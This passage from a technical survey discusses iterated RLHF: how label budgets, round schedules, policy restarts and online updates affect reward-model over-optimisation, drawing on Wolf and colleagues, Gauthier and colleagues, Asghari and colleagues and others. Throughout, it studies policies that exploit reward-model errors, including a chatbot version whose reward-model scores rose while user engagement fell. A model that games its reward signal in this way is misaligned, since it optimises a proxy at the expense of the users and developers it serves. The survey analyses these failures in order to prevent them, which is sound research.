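Gao and colleagues left the multi-round case for others to test. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested it with small open models. The policy had 410 million parameters. Most of the reward models had 70 million, and some runs used 160 million. The oracle was a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters. The prompts came from AlpacaFarm, a public set of instructions made for simulated preference experiments.

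In each round the current policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions and the gold reward model picked the better one. Wolf and colleagues then trained a new reward model for five passes over the labels and optimised the policy against it for 6,000 steps of PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement-learning algorithm). Their KL penalty had a coefficient of only 0.0001, which was weak enough to allow substantial over-optimisation. Every 300 steps they measured the gold reward on 2,000 held-out instructions. They ran four rounds and repeated nearly every configuration with eight random seeds.

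When they pooled all the labels and reset the policy to its starting point each round, the reward model's scores moved closer to the gold rewards with each round. The gold reward at a given KL divergence also rose, but by less each time. For most of the methods they tried, the gains tailed off after three rounds. Some over-optimisation remained after the fourth round with every method.

Earlier work had already used this procedure. Bai and colleagues mixed old and new labels and trained a fresh policy each time, and Xiong and colleagues pooled all earlier data in each of three rounds of DPO, as did Dong and colleagues. Wolf and colleagues added a comparison with the alternatives.

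Wolf and colleagues compared three ways of using the labels. The reward model could train on the latest 1,000 only, on a sample of 1,000 drawn equally from all rounds so far, or on everything. Training on everything worked best, most clearly at KL divergences between 50 and 200, and was already ahead in the second round. Sampling was slightly better than keeping only the latest labels, and all three methods were far better than stopping after one round. Past a divergence of about 200, the gold reward of the first-round policy collapsed to below zero, while that of the fourth-round policies stayed above zero. Wolf and colleagues also tried a sample in which every instruction appeared exactly once, in case repeated instructions were wasting space, but it made little difference.

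Over four rounds, pooling means the reward models go through 10,000 labels per pass instead of 4,000, but the extra computation is trivial compared with the cost of labels from people. The sampled version makes sense mainly when labels cost almost nothing.

A team could instead carry over the reward models themselves. Wolf and colleagues tried optimising the average score of all the reward models so far, the lowest of their scores (worst-case optimisation), and the score of a single model made by averaging their parameters. With reward models of 70 million parameters, neither averaging the scores nor averaging the parameters did noticeably better than using the latest model alone. With 160 million parameters, optimising the average score and optimising the lowest score gave the largest improvements, and by the fourth round both came close to the result from pooled labels.

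This seems to conflict with *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024), which found that cautious use of several reward models, combined with a small KL penalty, prevented over-optimisation without reducing performance. But Wolf and colleagues point out that their ensembles combined models trained on responses from different policies, whereas the earlier work combined models trained on the same kind of data. This difference probably matters a good deal. If the new reward model learns from the second round's labels that four paragraphs of reassurance are too many, the first reward model still gives such a reply a high score, and averaging the two undoes half of the correction. Taking the lowest score keeps the correction, but it also keeps every error in which an old model scores a good reply too low.

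The choice of where to restart the policy had the most dramatic failures. Wolf and colleagues compared going back to the starting policy, continuing from the latest policy, and interpolating between the two. The interpolation works on the parameters $\theta$ of the networks:

$$\theta_k^{\text{init}}=(1-\eta)\,\theta_{k-1}^{\text{init}}+\eta\,\theta_{k-1}.$$

Here $\theta_{k-1}^{\text{init}}$ and $\theta_{k-1}$ are the policy parameters at the start and end of the previous round. Setting $\eta=1$ continues from the latest policy, and smaller values undo part of the previous round's change.

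Going back to the starting policy each round was the most robust option, and continuing from the latest policy was the worst. Continued policies over-optimised in the first two rounds and did not recover. Their average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. The reward models did not cause this, since restarted policies improved in every round with labels sampled in the same way. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to the policy's loss of variety. After long optimisation it gives nearly the same response every time, so training has few alternatives to reinforce. Interpolated policies improved steadily on average, and improved more with the larger reward model, but runs that had over-optimised badly did not recover.

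Continuing from the previous round's policy can still be reasonable, because these policies trained for a fixed 6,000 steps rather than stopping at their peak. Wolf and colleagues say that early stopping matters for anyone who doesn't restart. Asghari and colleagues never restart their online policy, but they change it only slightly between batches of labels, so a new error has less time to grow before the next labels arrive. Restarting is safer when each round is long, but each new policy then has to use part of the same number of steps to relearn what the last one had already learned.

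One way to reduce that drawback is to restart the parameters but carry over some of the responses. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes fifteen successive versions of a chatbot for social conversation, developed between January 2024 and April 2025. Training began with supervised fine-tuning of a public Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters. The examples included responses that a reward model had picked from the output of a family of candidate models. In the reinforcement stage, the KL penalty measured the distance from a moving average of the initial and later policies. This resembles the interpolation of Wolf and colleagues, but applied to the penalty instead of the starting point. The paper doesn't test either choice against a simpler one.

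### Fresh labels or more labels?

The results of Wolf and colleagues don't prove that rounds make better use of a budget, because their fourth round used 4,000 labels and their first used only 1,000. Gao and colleagues had already shown that more labels reduce over-optimisation in a single round, so some improvement was to be expected even if all the labels had compared the starting policy's responses. The table shows what Wolf and colleagues ran, with the policy restarted in every round, and what they would have needed to run to test whether rounds make better use of a budget.

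| Procedure | Labels bought | Labels used for the last reward model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 1,000 | 1,000 | Gold reward below zero past a KL divergence of about 200 |
| Four rounds, latest labels only | 4,000 | 1,000 | Much better |
| Four rounds, equal sample from each | 4,000 | 1,000 | Slightly better again |
| Four rounds, all labels pooled | 4,000 | 4,000 | Best |
| One round with the whole budget | 4,000 | 4,000 | Not reported |

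A team with 4,000 labels would want to compare the last row with pooling, but neither the paper's main results nor its appendix includes that row. Running it would have taken little compute, since a four-round run took about 35 hours on one graphics processor and a single round should take roughly a quarter of that.

The final reward models in the first two rows each trained on 1,000 labels, for the same kind of instructions. The starting policy wrote the labelled responses in the first row, and a trained policy wrote them in the second. The second row's final policy was much better, which is good evidence that fresh labels help even when the number of labels is the same. However, the result comes from four seeds instead of eight, because the researchers ran short of computing time. It also doesn't settle the budget question, since the team had to buy the other 3,000 labels to obtain the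 policy that wrote the second row's responses.

Old labels also kept some of their value, since pooling them with the latest labels beat using the latest labels alone. One reason is that they add data. Another may be that they cover responses a restarted policy produces early in training. Such a policy begins with responses like the starting policy's and only later produces ones like the last policy's. The latest labels cover only the later responses. Pooled labels cover the full range, and so does the equal sample, which did slightly better than the latest labels with no more data. If this explanation is right, a team that continues from the latest policy would lose less by discarding old labels than a team that restarts. Wolf and colleagues did not test continuing from the latest policy with only the latest labels.

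The result of the missing run is also hard to predict because the algorithm, as Wolf and colleagues give it, reuses the same 1,000 instructions in every round. The pooled labels therefore cover each instruction four times. A team that collected all its labels in one round could label 4,000 different instructions instead, and that more varied set might bring its result closer to the pooled one than the first-round curve suggests.

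Other experiments kept the number of labels equal. The controlled test by Bai and colleagues and the simulation by Xiong and colleagues both favoured labels on later policies. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) also keeps the total fixed, for a model that takes images as well as text. Running DPO on three parts of one preference dataset in succession gave better overall results on the paper's in-house benchmark than a single stage of DPO. The three experiments differ in almost every other way. The test by Bai and colleagues is closest to the procedure that did best for Wolf and colleagues, since it fitted a new reward model to labels from earlier and later policies together and then trained a new policy. But its 44,000 labels don't include all the labels the team had used to train the later policies. Several rounds still look like a better choice than one, but the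 size of the advantage at 4,000 labels is unknown.

### Whether retraining can make errors worse

The loop is not guaranteed to converge. In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues call a reward model stable if a team that trains a policy on it, labels the new responses and refits it ends up with the same reward model. Known proofs that repeated retraining converges to a stable model require that small changes in the reward model lead to small changes in the policy's responses. Reinforcement learning doesn't satisfy this condition in general, because a slightly different score can make a completely different response the best one.

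Their measurements suggest the same problem. Besides average rewards, they compared the full distributions of predicted and gold rewards, after rescaling both to the same mean and variance. In every round, the two distributions diverged again once the policy had moved far enough, and they did so fastest in the first round. However, this comparison doesn't match scores response by response, so a reward model could match the gold distribution exactly and still rank the responses in the wrong order.

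Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, go further and argue that retraining on the current policy's responses can reinforce the errors that the policy exploits. Their starting point is that the policy affects its reward in two ways. It chooses responses with a high score now, and because those responses become training data, it also changes how the next reward model will score. Ordinary training takes account of the first effect and ignores the second. Gauthier and colleagues derive the missing term, and in a simplified setting, where the reward model learns from a numerical rating $U(y)$ for each response, an approximate version of it turns the policy's reward into

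$$r_\phi(y)-\gamma\,\big(r_\phi(y)-U(y)\big)\,\big\|\nabla_\phi r_\phi(y)\big\|^2.$$

The bracket is the amount by which the reward model overrates the response, and the last factor measures how strongly training on the response would change its own score. Overrated responses lose reward and underrated ones gain some, with $\gamma$ setting the strength. $U(y)$ is unknown without the oracle, so Gauthier and colleagues also propose an estimate that needs no further queries. They compare the two latest reward models and assume that a response whose score has just fallen is still overrated.

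In a toy problem that used ten numbers instead of a text, ordinary training moved towards the true optimum at first and then drifted away, while the corrected version reached it. The drift was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true reward, and using a larger reward model helped considerably even without the correction.

They then trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters over 500 small rounds. With a correction computed from the oracle's own preferences, the policy won 63% of its non-tied comparisons against a policy trained in the ordinary way. This version consults the oracle while choosing which response to train on, so it would use far more of a label budget than ordinary training. The query-free version is a fairer comparison, and it won 242 times, lost 201 times and tied 374 times against the same baseline. That advantage is small, and another run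 could easily erase it. Since both comparisons are against an ordinarily trained policy, they don't show that ordinary rounds made the language model worse than it was before.

The collapse in the toy problem probably conflicts less with Wolf and colleagues' results than it seems to. In the toy problem, the reward model trained on only the latest 50 samples, with five new ones arriving each time, and the policy never restarted. Someone following Wolf and colleagues' results would avoid a similar combination. Their pooled reward models kept improving over four rounds even though they had a hundredth of the gold model's parameters, so a small reward model does not lead to collapse by itself. According to both papers, a larger reward model makes the loop safer. It needs more computation but no more labels, so it is one of the more practical precautions for a team with a fixed label budget.

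Even after many rounds, training still has to stop before the policy over-optimises the reward model. In *CharacterFlywheel*, the twelfth version of the chatbot failed after a run of mostly successful versions. On prompts from users, the reward model scored its responses higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. On a separate set of prompts from internal testers, this win rate was 43.7%. When the developers released the version to a share of their users, the number of people who engaged with the chatbot hardly changed, and engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. The developers have since treated a win rate above 65%, or a wide gap between the two sets of prompts, as a sign of over-optimisation. One failure is weak evidence for such a precise threshold, but the check needs only the reward model and some prompts, so a team can run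 it after every round without requesting more preference labels.

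## Dividing the budget among rounds

A team that trains in rounds has to choose how many rounds to run and how many labels to collect in each. Both choices involve the same tradeoff. The early labels are used to train the policy that writes the responses for later comparisons, so a team that collects too few of them will pay raters to compare mediocre responses later. But the early labels are also based on responses that the final policy will no longer give. In the example of the panicking speaker, comparisons of warm replies with curt ones don't help much in deciding how much reassurance a warm reply should contain, but the team couldn't have asked raters about overlong reassurance until a policy had learned to write it.

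### An illustration with two rounds

Suppose the budget is 6,000 labels, with $n_1$ in the first round and the remaining $n_2$ in the second. Give each label a value between 0 and 1 for how much it helps the final policy. A first-round label compares two responses from the starting policy and has a value of 0.2. The value of a second-round label depends on how good the first round's policy was, and rises towards 1 as $n_1$ grows. The total number of useful labels is then

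$$V=0.2\,n_1+\big(1-e^{-n_1/m}\big)\,n_2.$$

The constant $m$ describes how many labels it takes to get a decent policy. Each second-round label has a value of 0.63 if $n_1=m$ and 0.95 if $n_1=3m$. This toy model uses made-up numbers and is useful only for seeing which way the conflict tends to resolve.

With $m=1{,}000$, the best first round has about 1,860 labels, or 31% of the budget, and gives about 3,870 useful labels. An equal split gives 3,450, and spending everything in one round gives 1,200. Moving one more label into the first round adds 0.2, makes every second-round label slightly more valuable, and costs the team one second-round label. At the best division these effects cancel, which happens when

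$$\Big(1+\frac{n_2}{m}\Big)e^{-n_1/m}=0.8.$$

If the policy learns more slowly, the first round should be larger. With $m=3{,}000$, the best share of the budget for the first round rises to about 47%, and an equal split is almost as good.

The total changes little near the best division. With $m=1{,}000$, any first round between 1,500 and 2,400 labels comes within about 3% of the maximum. For larger errors, making the first round too small is worse than making it too large. Halving the best first round, to 930 labels, loses about 610 useful labels, while adding 930 labels to it loses about 300. Since no team knows $m$, teams should err towards a larger first round.

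The best share for the first round also depends on the size of the budget. With $m$ still at 1,000, it is 58% for a budget of 1,000 labels and 7% for a budget of 60,000. The first round needs enough labels to produce a reasonable policy, and that number hardly changes as the budget grows.

The formula overstates the value of very small first rounds because it assumes that the first few labels improve the policy the most. Real reward models may need a minimum number of labels before they learn anything. That minimum was around 2,000 for the reward models that Gao and colleagues trained, so a first round of 1,860 would have been nearly useless. But 1,000 labels were enough for the small models of Wolf and colleagues to get useful second-round responses. Anyone planning with the toy model would have to find out roughly how many labels their own reward models need.

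### How many rounds

The toy model extends to more rounds if the value of a label depends on all the labels from earlier rounds. With 6,000 labels, $m=1{,}000$ and rounds of equal size, the totals are:

| Rounds | Labels per round | Useful labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,000 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 3,000 | 3,450 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 4,090 |
| 5 | 1,200 | 4,530 |
| 10 | 600 | 4,790 |
| 20 | 300 | 4,900 |

The total number of labels stays at about 5,000 or below however many rounds the team adds. Most of the gain comes from the second round, and going from ten rounds to twenty adds about 2%. Wolf and colleagues saw a similar pattern, with gains mostly tailing off after three rounds, although their later rounds also added labels.

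Adding rounds also makes the division among them matter less. The best division into two rounds beats an equal one by 12%, but no schedule of any kind can beat ten equal rounds by more than about 5%. A team that can run many rounds probably doesn't need to think hard about their sizes.

Each extra round takes training time, and the team may have to wait for it to finish. A reward model fitted to a small batch can also be worse than the one it replaces. The toy model omits both drawbacks, but the useful number of rounds depends more on them than on the shape of the curve.

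### Three schedules for a language model

In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) compared three schedules for training the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 in three rounds of DPO. They divided 30,000 instructions among the rounds so that the number per round increased, stayed constant or decreased. Their oracle was PairRM, a public model that compares two responses.

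In each round, the current policy wrote eight responses to every instruction. From the 28 possible pairs, the team picked the one with the smallest implicit reward margin, where the predicted winner was least certain. It then sent the oracle only the half of the instructions with the smallest margins. In single-round tests, choosing small margins had worked better than choosing at random.

| Schedule | Instructions per round | Labels per round | Win rate, gold reward model | Win rate, GPT-4 |
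|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing | 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 | 2,500, 5,000, 7,500 | 19.06% | 12.05% |
| Constant | 10,000, 10,000, 10,000 | 5,000, 5,000, 5,000 | 19.57% | 13.11% |
| Decreasing | 15,000, 10,000, 5,000 | 7,500, 5,000, 2,500 | 19.41% | 13.49% |

The win rates are against GPT-4's responses on AlpacaEval 2.0, a public set of instructions, judged by either the gold reward model or GPT-4. The label counts in the table assume that the oracle labelled half of the instructions, as described in the procedure. Elsewhere the paper gives 30,000 training instances for each schedule, probably meaning instructions. Under either reading, the three schedules used equal numbers of labels.

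Yang and colleagues conclude that a decreasing schedule is slightly better than a constant one and much better than an increasing one. They suggest that a team should use more of its budget at the start because the quality of later data depends on the policy trained earlier. Their results support this ranking only weakly. The constant schedule scores slightly higher under the gold reward model, which supplied the labels used to train the policy, while the decreasing schedule leads by 0.38 percentage points under GPT-4. The paper gives no error bars, and AlpacaEval has only 805 instructions, so chance could easily produce gaps of this size. The 1.44-point gap between decreasing and increasing under GPT-4 is more suggestive, but the same gap is only 0.35 points under the gold reward model.

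The explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't always favour a decreasing schedule. Dividing the toy model's 6,000 labels in the same proportions gives about 4,310 useful labels for the increasing schedule, 4,090 for the constant one and 3,490 for the decreasing one when $m=1{,}000$. With $m=3{,}000$, the constant schedule gives the most, at 2,850, and the other two give about 2,660 and 2,680. The decreasing schedule is best only when $m$ is above about 5,600, nearly the entire budget. Its lead over the constant schedule is less than 1% at $m=6{,}000$ and about 9% at $m=12{,}000$. Spending more at the start is therefore better if the policy learns slowly compared with the number of labels the team can buy, and otherwise an even or increasing schedule is better.

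The policy in this experiment also had a head start, because Yang and colleagues had already trained it on 10,000 examples from a public preference dataset, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with one round of DPO. Their first round was therefore the policy's second round of preference training, and much of the early learning may already have happened. If so, the schedule would matter less than it would for a team starting from a policy with no preference training. The small differences in the table are consistent with this.

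DPO also tied the number of policy updates to the number of labels, because each round continued from the previous policy and made one pass through only that round's labels, in batches of 128. A round with 2,500 labels made about 20 updates, and a round with 7,500 made about 59. Under the increasing schedule, the policy changed the most in the final round, when no further labels were available to correct new errors. This may explain the schedule's lower score from GPT-4 as well as the reason given in the paper does. In a loop with a separate reward model, the team can choose the amount of policy training independently of the number of labels, so the schedule wouldn't have this side effect.

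### Three rounds against one

The same paper compares three constant rounds with a single round that used all 30,000 instructions. The single-round policy did worse than the three-round policy trained on small-margin pairs, even though it apparently used twice as many labels. The single-round version labelled a pair for every instruction, while the three-round version did so for only half of them.

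Yang and colleagues credit the discarding for this result, so it is weaker evidence for rounds than it looks. In their single-round tests, adding the pairs with the largest margins had made the policy worse, so the 15,000 extra labels may have hurt performance. A single round with only the 15,000 smallest-margin pairs would have separated the two explanations, but they don't report one for this comparison.

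In their three-round run with randomly chosen pairs and 5,000 labels per round, the policy improved moderately in the first one or two rounds and then got worse. With small-margin pairs and the same number of labels, it improved in all three rounds. A team that adds rounds without changing anything else may therefore gain little after the second.

Part of the problem could be that this procedure never restarts the policy or reuses old labels. Wolf and colleagues got their best results by doing both, with pairs they had not specially selected. They also used a separate reward model, so the two experiments don't contradict each other. But the results suggest that the right number of rounds depends on what the team carries over from one round to the next.

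### Schedules for robots and games

Researchers who trained simulated robots faced the same choice earlier. Christiano and colleagues used a decreasing schedule that they called "label annealing". On the robotics tasks, they collected a quarter of the labels before training, on clips of an agent that moved at random. On the Atari games, they collected 500 of the 5,500 labels that way. After that, the labelling rate after $T$ frames of training was roughly proportional to

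$$\frac{c}{T+c},$$

where $c$ was 2 million frames for robotics and 5 million for Atari. Once $T$ is much larger than $c$, twice as much training means half as many queries per frame. The number of labels after the start grows like $\log(1+T/c)$, so on Atari about half of them arrived within the first quarter of the run.

Christiano and colleagues collected labels at a decreasing rate so that the reward model would be good from the start and could still be corrected when the agent reached new situations. On Atari, they also trained the reward model for 200 passes over the initial labels before the agent began to learn, because an agent that follows an untrained reward model may permanently learn a bad policy. They compared their schedule with collecting all the labels at the start, which did poorly, but not with collecting them at a constant rate. Their results therefore support spreading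 labels out, but they don't show that the rate should fall.

People also don't keep to a schedule as closely as a simulated oracle does. The contractors' uneven hours made the annealing only approximate. In the run with the one-legged hopping robot, progress was irregular because one contractor departed from the usual timing. A team that plans a precise schedule for human raters can expect similar deviations.

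*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), a method for training agents on few preferences, instead used an even schedule, requesting the same number of labels at regular intervals. Total budgets were 400, 700 or 1,400 labels on tasks such as making a four-legged robot walk. With 1,400 labels, the agent matched one trained directly on the true score. A reimplementation of Christiano and colleagues' older method fell short of its own equivalent trained on the true score, even with up to 2,100 labels.

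PEBBLE instead deals with the weak early labels by having the agent explore on its own for 10,000 time steps before the first query, with a reward for reaching situations unlike those it has already seen. The first clips then show a variety of coherent movements that the teacher can judge, instead of random twitching. Adding this phase to the older method also improved its results on two of the tasks.

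In the toy model, this kind of exploration would raise the value of a first-round label. If that value increases from 0.2 to 0.5, with $m=1{,}000$, the total rises from 3,870 to about 4,480 useful labels, and the best share of labels to collect in the first round goes from 31% to 38%. Supervised fine-tuning already does something similar for a language model by making its responses coherent before the team collects any preference labels. The team could still make its first comparisons more informative by sampling more varied responses.

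The most direct test of schedules in this field is in *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark built around simulated teachers. The researchers ran PEBBLE with an error-free oracle and the same total number of queries under three schedules. The even schedule kept the number of queries per session constant, the decaying schedule started with twice as many and shrank, and the increasing schedule started with half as many and grew. Over ten runs each, neither the decaying nor the increasing schedule brought a big gain on most tasks, and the researchers judged both less effective than the even schedule.

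This is better evidence than the language-model comparison because it has repeated runs and several tasks. It also agrees with the toy model's prediction that the exact division hardly matters once there are enough rounds. The tasks are very different from writing text, though, and the agents began with no useful skills. Starting without skills should make early labels more important than they are for language models, yet doubling them still didn't help much.

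### Evidence from ordinary classification

A similar question comes up in active learning, where a model chooses which examples to have labelled. In *Learning to Sample*, Shao, Wang and Liu (2019) trained classifiers based on decision trees over 20 rounds of labelling. They compared dividing the labels equally among rounds with halving the number every round, and report that the equal division did better in almost all cases.

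Their detailed results are less one-sided. On four datasets for deciding whether two records describe the same person or publication, equal division did better in 14 of 24 comparisons and halving in 7, with 3 ties. Six of halving's seven wins came at the smaller budgets tested on each dataset. Its largest win was on a voter register at the smallest budget, where halving scored 0.571 on a scale from 0 to 1 and equal division scored 0.324. This fits the toy model, in which a smaller budget calls for a larger share at the start.

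Halving is an extreme schedule that spends half the budget in the first round and over 99% within seven, so the comparison is partly between twenty rounds and about seven. The classifier also picks records from a fixed collection, and early labels affect only which ones it picks next. In preference training, the policy writes the responses that raters compare, so a poor first round limits which responses the later labels can cover. The result is therefore weak support for equal division here.

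An even schedule is a sensible default for three or more rounds. It came first or close to first in both direct comparisons of schedules, and using it doesn't require knowing $m$. The case for a larger first round is strongest when the budget is small or the starting policy is poor.

### How often to refresh the reward model

The number of rounds also determines how much the policy trains before its reward model changes. *Visualising Policy-Reward Interplay to Inform Zeroth-Order Preference Optimisation of Large Language Models* (Galatolo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested several update intervals with a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy. After training on a share of the prompts, the policy wrote new responses to them, a larger Llama model judged each pair, and the team updated the reward model. Updating after every 5% of the dataset made this process unstable. Updating after every 20% gave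 the policy time to learn from the current reward model before it changed.

Intervals of 5% and 20% correspond to twenty rounds and five rounds. The finding is a remark in an appendix, without figures, so we can't tell how bad the instability was or at what interval between 5% and 20% it stopped. Still, it shows that more frequent updates can be worse, which the toy model leaves out.

A shortage of labels is probably not the whole explanation. The main dataset had 161,000 training examples, so an update after 5% of it would have had about 8,000 new comparisons. Wolf and colleagues needed only 1,000 per round, but they pooled labels and restarted the policy. Galatolo and colleagues instead updated the previous reward model on the newest comparisons and continued from the previous policy, so any drift in either model carried over to the next round.

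The online procedure of Asghari and colleagues, which also never restarts, uses much shorter rounds but makes only a small update in each. If rounds are short, then, each update should either be small or use the old labels along with the new ones.

Each refresh of the reward model also makes old scores out of date. PEBBLE stores the agent's past experience and reuses it for training, so Lee and colleagues rescored all of it whenever the reward model changed. On the four-legged walking task, rescoring significantly improved performance with the same 1,400 queries. A language-model team that stores responses from earlier rounds should also rescore them before reusing them for training. Rescoring takes computation but no extra work from the people who supply the labels.

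### Changing the schedule during training

Teams fix all of these schedules before collecting any labels, when they know the least about how quickly the policy will learn. B-Pref (Lee et al.) suggests adaptive schedules as a next step, for example using meta-gradients, which adjust the settings of a learning procedure by gradient descent while it runs. Adaptive schedules may be practical for simulated robots, because a scripted oracle can provide labels at any time. They are harder to use with human raters, whose hours often have to be reserved weeks ahead.

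A simpler approach uses labels the team has to buy anyway. Before training on a new batch, the team can check how often the old reward model predicts which response raters preferred. If its accuracy is about the same as on held-out labels from the previous round, the policy probably hasn't moved far, and the team can train it for longer before starting the next round. A sharp drop in accuracy suggests that the policy now produces responses the reward model scores unreliably, so more labels on those responses are likely to be worthwhile. Accuracy can also drop because the paired responses are closer in quality, so it helps to compare only pairs on which raters expressed a clear preference.

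Labels can also help the team decide when to stop, if some pairs compare the new policy's responses with the previous policy's. With 1,000 such labels, the standard error of the win rate is about 1.6 percentage points, so a win rate of 55% is good evidence of progress, whereas 51% could easily be chance. The team has to choose these pairs at random, because picking only close or uncertain pairs would pull the win rate towards 50% and could hide real progress.

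## Updating after every small batch of labels

Asghari and colleagues updated their reward model and policy after every 64 labels. In simulation, the policy did as well with fewer than 20,000 labels as one trained offline on 200,000. They believe nobody had shown a tenfold saving before. They extended two fitted curves to project a thousandfold saving at a million labels.

Some of the same researchers had tried part of this idea earlier. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) fitted a reward model to labels as they arrived and used its uncertainty to choose the next queries. The method reached high performance with far fewer queries, but they used the reward model to pick the best of several responses and did not train the policy on it.

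### Four procedures with the same number of labels

Unlike most of the experiments described so far, *Efficient Exploration at Scale* compares its procedures at equal label counts. The policy is a nine-billion-parameter model from Gemma, Google's family of open models. The oracle is a reward model built on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human preferences. All the procedures use the same 200,000 training prompts.

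| Procedure | When the models change | Which responses the oracle compares |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Once, after all the labels | Two from the starting policy |
| Periodic | After every 400 batches (25,600 labels), from scratch | Two from the latest policy |
| Online | Slightly, after every batch of 64 | Two from the current policy |
| Online with information-directed queries | Slightly, after every batch of 64 | The two, out of sixteen from the current policy, whose comparison is most uncertain |

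The periodic procedure is a weak comparison at small budgets. It compares only the starting policy's responses until it has collected 25,600 labels, so at 20,000 labels it is still identical to offline training. A team with 20,000 labels would be more likely to consider five or ten rounds of 2,000 to 4,000 labels each, which none of the four procedures does. At the budget where it reports its main result, the experiment therefore compares very frequent updates with no updates, and it doesn't show how much of the benefit ten ordinary rounds would have given.

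### One update of the online procedure

After each batch, the reward model takes one small training step on the 64 new labels, using the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The policy then learns through a variation of REINFORCE, an old and simple algorithm that raises the probability of a sampled response in proportion to some signal of its quality. Here the signal is the predicted chance that the response beats another one, minus one half. Leaving out some details, the policy's parameters $\theta$ change by

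$$\eta\sum\Big(P_\phi(Y\succ Y'\mid X)-\tfrac12+\varepsilon\Big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(Y\mid X),$$

where $\eta$ sets the step size and each response in a pair takes a turn as $Y$. If the reward model gives the warm reply to the panicking speaker a 73% chance of beating the curt one, the warm reply's signal is 0.23 and the curt reply's is −0.23, before adding the constant $\varepsilon$.

Subtracting one half means that a response gains probability only if it beats its rival more often than not. The signal is also bounded. A predicted reward margin of 3 gives a signal of 0.45, and a margin of 30 gives only 0.5. If the reward model gives one strange response far too high a reward, that response therefore can't dominate the update as it could if the signal were the reward itself.

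The policy learns from the labelled pair and also from the best and worst of the sixteen responses to each prompt. Twenty thousand labels are enough for only about 312 updates, but the policy generates about 320,000 responses to the labelled prompts.

The procedure also keeps the policy close to an anchor, as the KL penalty does in ordinary RLHF, except that the anchor moves during training. A fixed anchor would increasingly restrict the policy as it improved. Moving the anchor limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it eventually goes, so it offers less protection against over-optimisation over a long run, and that protection has to come mostly from the fresh labels.

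### The affirmative nudge

The constant $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number that Asghari and colleagues call an affirmative nudge. With a made-up value of 0.02, the signals in the example become 0.25 and −0.21. The nudge raises the signal for both responses slightly, so two equally good responses both become a little more likely. Asghari and colleagues added it because performance kept collapsing during online training, a problem they call tanking and describe as common in RLHF. They say they had to overcome tanking before they could benefit from online updates.

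It is surprising that such a constant does anything. If the policy's own samples are left unfiltered, adding the same number to every signal has no effect on average, because the probabilities of all responses must sum to one:

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=0.$$

In this procedure, however, the policy samples each token from only the five most likely, so the nudge should on average move probability towards those five and away from all the others. Making a bad response less likely does not determine where the lost probability goes, and some of it may end up on tokens that make no sense in context. The nudge would counteract this. This is one possible explanation, and selecting the best and worst responses complicates it.

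The collapse may also have to do with the reward model. Gauthier and colleagues extend their theory of collapse from numerical ratings to pairwise labels, but their pairs contain one response from the current policy and one from a reference policy. Here both responses come from the current policy, so the theory doesn't apply directly.

### A reward model with a hundred opinions

To choose informative queries, Asghari and colleagues estimate the reward model's uncertainty with an ensemble of small networks attached to the one large network that reads the prompt and response. They train the policy on the reward model's main output, a point estimate, and use the ensemble only to choose queries.

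Each of the 100 ensemble members adds the outputs of two small networks to the point estimate. Both networks start with random weights, but the prior network never changes, while the differential network learns from every batch of labels. To predict the labels correctly, the differential network has to compensate for the prior network's random output. The members' predictions should therefore agree on responses like those in the labelled pairs. On unfamiliar responses, the random weights still affect the predictions, so they disagree.

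Training the ensemble leaves the large network unchanged, and the ensemble adds well under 5% to its nine billion parameters. This takes much less memory and computation than keeping even two complete reward models, let alone a hundred.

For each prompt, the sixteen responses form 120 possible pairs. The procedure sends the oracle the pair on which the members' predicted preferences vary most, the same criterion Christiano and colleagues used with three networks. One prompt asks whether a comment about getting water from lettuce and cucumbers is positive or negative. The lowest-variance pair is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a label on it would be nearly useless. The highest-variance pair is "positive" and "Neutral".

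Asghari and colleagues produced this example with the reward model's initial parameters, before it had learned from any labels. The members differ at this stage only because of their random weights. They disagree most about responses that the large network represents differently, so the rule at first picks two responses with different content. It can take account of what the reward model has learned only after training on labels begins.

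### How much comes from updating and how much from selection

Periodic, plain online and information-directed training all did much better than offline training, and the information-directed version did best. A review in the newsletter The Weekly Salt, *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, notes that periodic and plain online training helped but did not match the information-directed version. Plain online training by itself must therefore reduce the number of labels needed by less than tenfold, and selection must account for some of the total saving.

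The comparison between the two online procedures doesn't fully isolate the effect of query selection, because their reward models also differ. The information-directed version computes the point estimate with a small network with two hidden layers, while the other procedures use a single linear layer. If the network learns faster from the same labels, part of the gain credited to query selection comes from the network.

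An independent experiment in *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026), using public prompts and three smaller models, gives some idea of what selection can add when training is already online. Singhal, Huang and Fayek compared a baseline of online DPO, which labels 128 new pairs for every update without selection, with SEA, an earlier method that uses an ensemble to choose pairs, and with their own method, AERO. They object that existing methods, including that of Asghari and colleagues, send every prompt to the oracle even when the reward model is already reliable on it. AERO sends only the prompts on which its ensemble disagrees most and uses the ensemble to label the others.

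A large model judged the policies on AlpacaEval 2.0, with a correction for length. For each model, the table shows the first checkpoint at which the other two methods equalled or passed online DPO's best score.

| Model | Online DPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 12.85% at 64,000 queries | 13.34% at 27,300 | 13.55% at 6,800 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 40.47% at 38,400 | 40.56% at 9,300 | 40.60% at 6,600 |
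| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 10.16% at 38,400 | 10.28% at 9,300 | 10.71% at 16,900 |

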